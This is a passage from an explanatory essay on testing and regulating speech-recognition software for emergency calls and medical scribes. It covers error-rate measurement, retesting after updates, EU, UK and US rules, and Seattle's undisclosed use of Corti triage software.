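To test the fit with the workflow, the service can measure how long call-takers need to get the address and to start CPR instructions. Even accurate text could slow them down, because reading takes attention away from listening. To test human review, the service can have an actor give the address as 15 Mill Lane while the screen shows 50 Mill Lane, and measure how often the call-taker corrects it before sending a crew.

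The claim about incident reporting also needs a number. If 2% of calls have a critical error, the service should expect about 38 such calls a week. If staff report two a week, about 95% go unreported, and a month with few reports is weak evidence of safety.

### From "passed on these sources" to "safe in this service"

A supplier may show that its product passed tests on noisy, accented and telephone speech. To conclude that the product is safe for its own use, the service also has to assume that the test recordings resemble its calls, that the score reflects the harm errors could cause, that the supplier tested the configuration the service will use, and that staff will catch enough of the remaining errors. A good benchmark result doesn't make any of these assumptions true, and they are easy to leave unstated.

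Assuming that call-takers will catch the software's errors can make a weak safety case look strong. Suppose a service takes 100,000 calls a year, the software gets the address wrong in 2% of them, and call-takers working from the audio alone also get it wrong in 2%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of calls, or 40 a year. But a bad line makes both more likely to get the address wrong. If they failed on the same calls, the total would be 2,000 a year. The service can estimate the real overlap during a background pilot by comparing the transcript, the address the call-taker typed and the place where the crew found the patient.

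Even that comparison doesn't show how the text affects the call-taker, who may doubt a correctly heard "15" after seeing "50" on the screen. A background pilot hides the text from staff, so the service should follow it with simulated calls and then a limited live trial in which some randomly chosen shifts have the transcript and others don't. This step is worth taking because, in the Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest alerts, the software's accuracy did not measurably improve what dispatchers did.

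The safety case should compare the service using the product with the service as it works now. Call-takers already mishear addresses, and a transcript may help them correct some of those mistakes. A product with a critical error in 2% of calls could make the service safer or more dangerous, depending on which errors it prevents and which it causes.

### Testing the exact product that staff will use

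The same model can perform differently depending on which company runs it. CASABLANCA's *Why Your ASR Benchmark Isn't Telling You the Whole Truth*, a post on a company's research blog, quotes measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Whisper Large V3 had a WER of 4.1% when hosted by fal.ai, 4.5% by together.ai and 10.1% by Replicate. Nvidia's Parakeet TDT 0.6B V3 had a WER of 4.5% when hosted by together.ai and 6.4% by Nvidia. A hospital that relied on the best Whisper result but bought the worst-performing service would get about two and a half times as many errors as it expected.

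The cause is unclear. In tests on 1,000 German recordings, CASABLANCA found that storing the model's numbers less precisely, or changing how the decoder chose words, changed Whisper's WER only slightly. Removing punctuation before scoring changed the WER by up to five points, but this can't explain differences between hosts that Artificial Analysis scored in the same way. Hosts rarely disclose their exact model version or how they prepare the audio, so a customer can't tell which is responsible. How a host splits recordings could matter, and so could how it removes silence, as in Mansoor and colleagues' tests of whispered dictation.

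The test record should list the model version, host, prompt, voice activity detector, language setting, any custom vocabulary and the audio format. Testers should send recordings through the connection that live calls will use. If the supplier can't guarantee that this configuration won't change, the results show only how the system performed on the day of the test.

### When an update calls for a retest

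The right retest depends on what has changed.

| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| Model, prompt, host or voice activity detector | Run stored calls through both versions, then run the new one in the background |
| Phone system or headsets | Grade new calls, since stored recordings don't contain the change |
| Custom list of street or drug names | Run stored calls, and look for listed names that nobody said |
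| Screen layout | Simulated calls with staff |
| A new use, such as alerts or automatic address entry | A new safety case and a new check of the law |

Running both versions on the same stored calls saves a lot of grading, because graders need to recheck only the calls where the transcripts differ. Suppose the new version adds a critical error in eight calls and removes one in a single call. If the versions were equally good, each of those nine calls would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of eight or more going against the new version would be

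(9 + 1) / 2⁹ = 10 / 512 ≈ 2%

The new version is therefore probably worse. An update can also reduce errors overall but increase them for one group. If an update removes critical errors from 12 calls but adds them to six others, all from children, the service should investigate before accepting it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer of a medical device that contains AI submit a plan that describes future changes, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. A hospital or ambulance service could write a similar plan into its contract, with a notice period and the right to stay on the old version until the new one passes the tests.

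### The EU's rules for emergency calls

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses. Point 5(d) covers AI systems intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to send or prioritise emergency services, or to prioritise patients in emergency care. Suppliers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep technical records, design for human oversight and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The Act doesn't prescribe a measure of accuracy for speech recognition, so a supplier might state only the word error rate (WER) unless forthcoming technical standards require more.

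Software that only transcribes calls appears to fall outside point 5(d). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include relevant examples.

| Product | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Transcribes poor-quality or panicked calls and picks out keywords | Outside point 5(d) |
| Transcribes calls, compares them with past ones and helps the call-taker judge severity | High-risk |
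| Marks waiting calls as life-threatening, while a person decides what to do | High-risk |

The first two products are similar, since both transcribe the call and look for keywords. The entry applies if the software also helps to judge how serious the call is. A product that labels a call "possible cardiac arrest" would be covered, while one that only highlights the word "breathing" probably would not.

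A supplier can't avoid the high-risk category just by leaving the final decision to a person, because the Commission treats human oversight as one of the duties that come with high-risk status. The Commission allows exemptions for narrow or preparatory tasks, and the person's role can help show that a task qualifies.

Splitting a product into parts doesn't avoid the category either. If one model transcribes the call, another estimates the urgency, and their joint output materially influences a decision, the Commission would assess them as one system. The Copenhagen alerts worked this way. A service that buys a transcriber now and adds an urgency model later should recheck the classification.

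These guidelines are still a draft, which was open for consultation until 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says that there is no formal timetable for adopting them and that they will not be binding even once adopted. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

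The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They moved the start date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms. The duty to report serious incidents starts for these systems on the same day, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Some triage software is also a medical device, and if it needs an outside assessment under the device rules, it falls under a separate part of the Act that applies from 2 August 2028.

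Systems in use before the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This gives suppliers a reason to install products early and then avoid major updates, even ones that would reduce errors. An emergency service that buys a product in 2027 could use the contract to ask for the documents required for high-risk systems, instead of waiting for the law to take effect.

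### The UK's rules for scribes and dictation

In England, two NHS standards already require safety cases for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. Both organisations must keep a hazard log, write a clinical safety case and appoint a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician trained in managing these risks. The manufacturer's case can't replace the hospital's, because the manufacturer doesn't know the hospital's rooms, patients and working habits.

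NHS England's guidance on ambient scribes, published in April 2025, tells organisations to meet these standards and assess the effects on data protection before using a scribe. It treats software that only produces a transcript as unlikely to be a medical device, and software that also summarises the consultation as likely to be one.

By August 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) had not classified scribes as medical devices. The Next Web reported that month that 27 different scribes were in use in the English health service, with no England-wide oversight. There is no central check on their accuracy, but the duties under DCB0129 and DCB0160 still apply.

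Classifying a scribe as a medical device would not necessarily lead to independent testing, because manufacturers of most products in Class I, the lowest-risk class, declare for themselves that they meet the rules. A hospital's own DCB0160 safety case is more useful to it, provided the safety case includes error rates from the hospital's consultations. The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate, so two hospitals could set very different limits for the same scribe.

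### The US rules and standards for 911 centres

The FDA generally doesn't regulate ordinary dictation software or scribe software that only drafts notes of an appointment, because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took many administrative and record-keeping functions out of the legal definition of a medical device. Scribe software that also suggests diagnoses or treatments may count as a device, unless the clinician can independently review the basis for each suggestion and the software meets the law's other conditions.

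This division depends on what the supplier intends the software to do, so it doesn't closely match the harm the software can do. A scribe that writes "50 milligrams" instead of "50 micrograms" can cause an overdose without recommending anything.

The best-known standards for 911 centres do not limit transcript errors. A 2020 standard from the National Emergency Number Association, for example, has targets for answering 911 calls (90% within 15 seconds and 95% within 20) but no comparable limit for errors in a transcript. A centre that wants one has to set its own, and has to write it into the contract to bind the supplier.

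### Seattle's undisclosed use of AI

Seattle shows what can happen when no rule requires a service to measure or publish its results. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026), a Seattle Times investigation, describes how the city's fire department uses software from the Danish company Corti. The software has monitored all 911 medical calls since December 2023. When it rates a call as suitable for a nurse line in Texas, it prompts the dispatcher to transfer the caller. The department didn't tell callers about the software, and the city didn't review it under its surveillance ordinance.

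In its defence, the department says that trained dispatchers make every decision and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. It also calls its approach conservative, because it uses live prompts only for the nurse line. However, it had no figures to share on whether the software had improved or worsened outcomes for callers.

In 2024 a Corti news release credited the company's software with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. The department later corrected this to 32%. Neither figure measures how many of the transferred callers needed an ambulance. The city wasn't tracking how long those callers waited for an ambulance, so it lacked the most obvious way to detect harm.

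The department's medical director had hoped that the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line more consistently. According to a report on a talk he gave in 2025, that didn't happen, but he still described the system as validated and proposed using it for more serious calls. A safety case would have made this harder, because it would have recorded both the claim about consistency and its failure.

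The lack of data also makes it impossible to say whether the software has harmed anyone. In 2022 a retiree whom dispatchers had sent to the nurse line waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, never received care and was later found dead. The live prompts began the following year, so they played no part. The relaxed standards for ambulance waits that applied in 2022 were still in place when Beekman reported on them.

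In 2019 one of the city's technology officers warned the department that using AI on medical calls carried equity risks, and recommended steps to reduce them, including a plan to share details with the public. Those recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere", according to a Seattle Times story in The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that the memo covered bias based on accent, disability and race, and that experts have called for the department to suspend the software until it completes a public evaluation. Measuring critical errors by accent and disability would have addressed part of the warning.

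In September, a city councilmember responded to the first reports by insisting that "humans must be in the loop" (KIRO 7, *‘Humans must be in the loop’*, 2026). Dispatchers already were, so this demand alone would change little. Officials were also considering tracking ambulance waits (FireRescue1, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*, 2026), which would provide some of the missing evidence.

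The department has been more open about a newer product. Its *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment*, dated 31 August 2026, describes a trial of at least six months in which another Corti program transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. Crews tell patients about the program and switch it off if a patient objects. They correct the transcript before a language model extracts the medical facts, then check those facts before copying them into the record.

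These are sensible protections, and the department acknowledges that transcription errors in healthcare can affect lives. But the assessment has no maximum error rate, even though the form asks for metrics. No recordings will be kept in the trial either, so nobody will be able to replay a disputed word or measure errors against the audio. Crews can compare the transcript only with their notes and memory. Where the transcript and notes differ, the department treats the handwritten notes as correct, although one reason for the trial is that crews often estimate the times they write down.

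The department also justifies the trial by pointing out that hospitals and doctors' offices have used such software for many years. That record is only weak evidence that the software will work at a roadside with several people talking, and a safety case should test whether performance in one setting carries over to the other.

### The case for lighter and for stricter rules

Strict rules can delay software that would help. The Commission's example of a transcriber that falls outside point 5(d) saves call-takers the time of asking panicked callers to repeat things. Existing records are also flawed. Seattle's ambulance crews abbreviate so heavily that other staff sometimes misunderstand their notes. If a full approval process delayed a better system by two years, patients would remain exposed to the old errors during that time. Requiring approval for every update could also keep services on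 an older, less accurate model.

Rules are also hard to follow when they arrive before the technical standards. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay to December 2027 gives the EU's standards committee time to publish its standards. Companies that follow those standards will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. Without the standards, a small supplier might spend heavily on documents and still not know whether the documents were sufficient.

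One argument for stricter rules is that market pressure and complaints, which might improve an ordinary product, work poorly for software used on 911 calls. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Beekman that people call 911 because they have to, so they can't avoid the software by choosing another provider. Callers also can't see the transcript or know that a word in it was wrong.

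A transcription error can cause harm even if no software interprets the text, which is another reason to question exempting transcription from the rules. If "he isn't breathing" is transcribed as "he is breathing", a call-taker who relies on the transcript can misjudge the urgency just as an urgency model can. The call-taker can ask the caller again, but the service has to measure how often call-takers do so in time.

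The argument for lighter rules is stronger against long approval processes than against a duty to measure errors and publish the results. If two people each listened once to the same 900 four-minute calls, they would need 120 hours in total, plus time to record their grades and settle differences. Seattle pays Corti about $260,000 a year. A rule requiring a graded local sample, separate results for the main groups of callers and public notice of each major change would add little to the cost of a contract that size, and services could still adopt products that pass.
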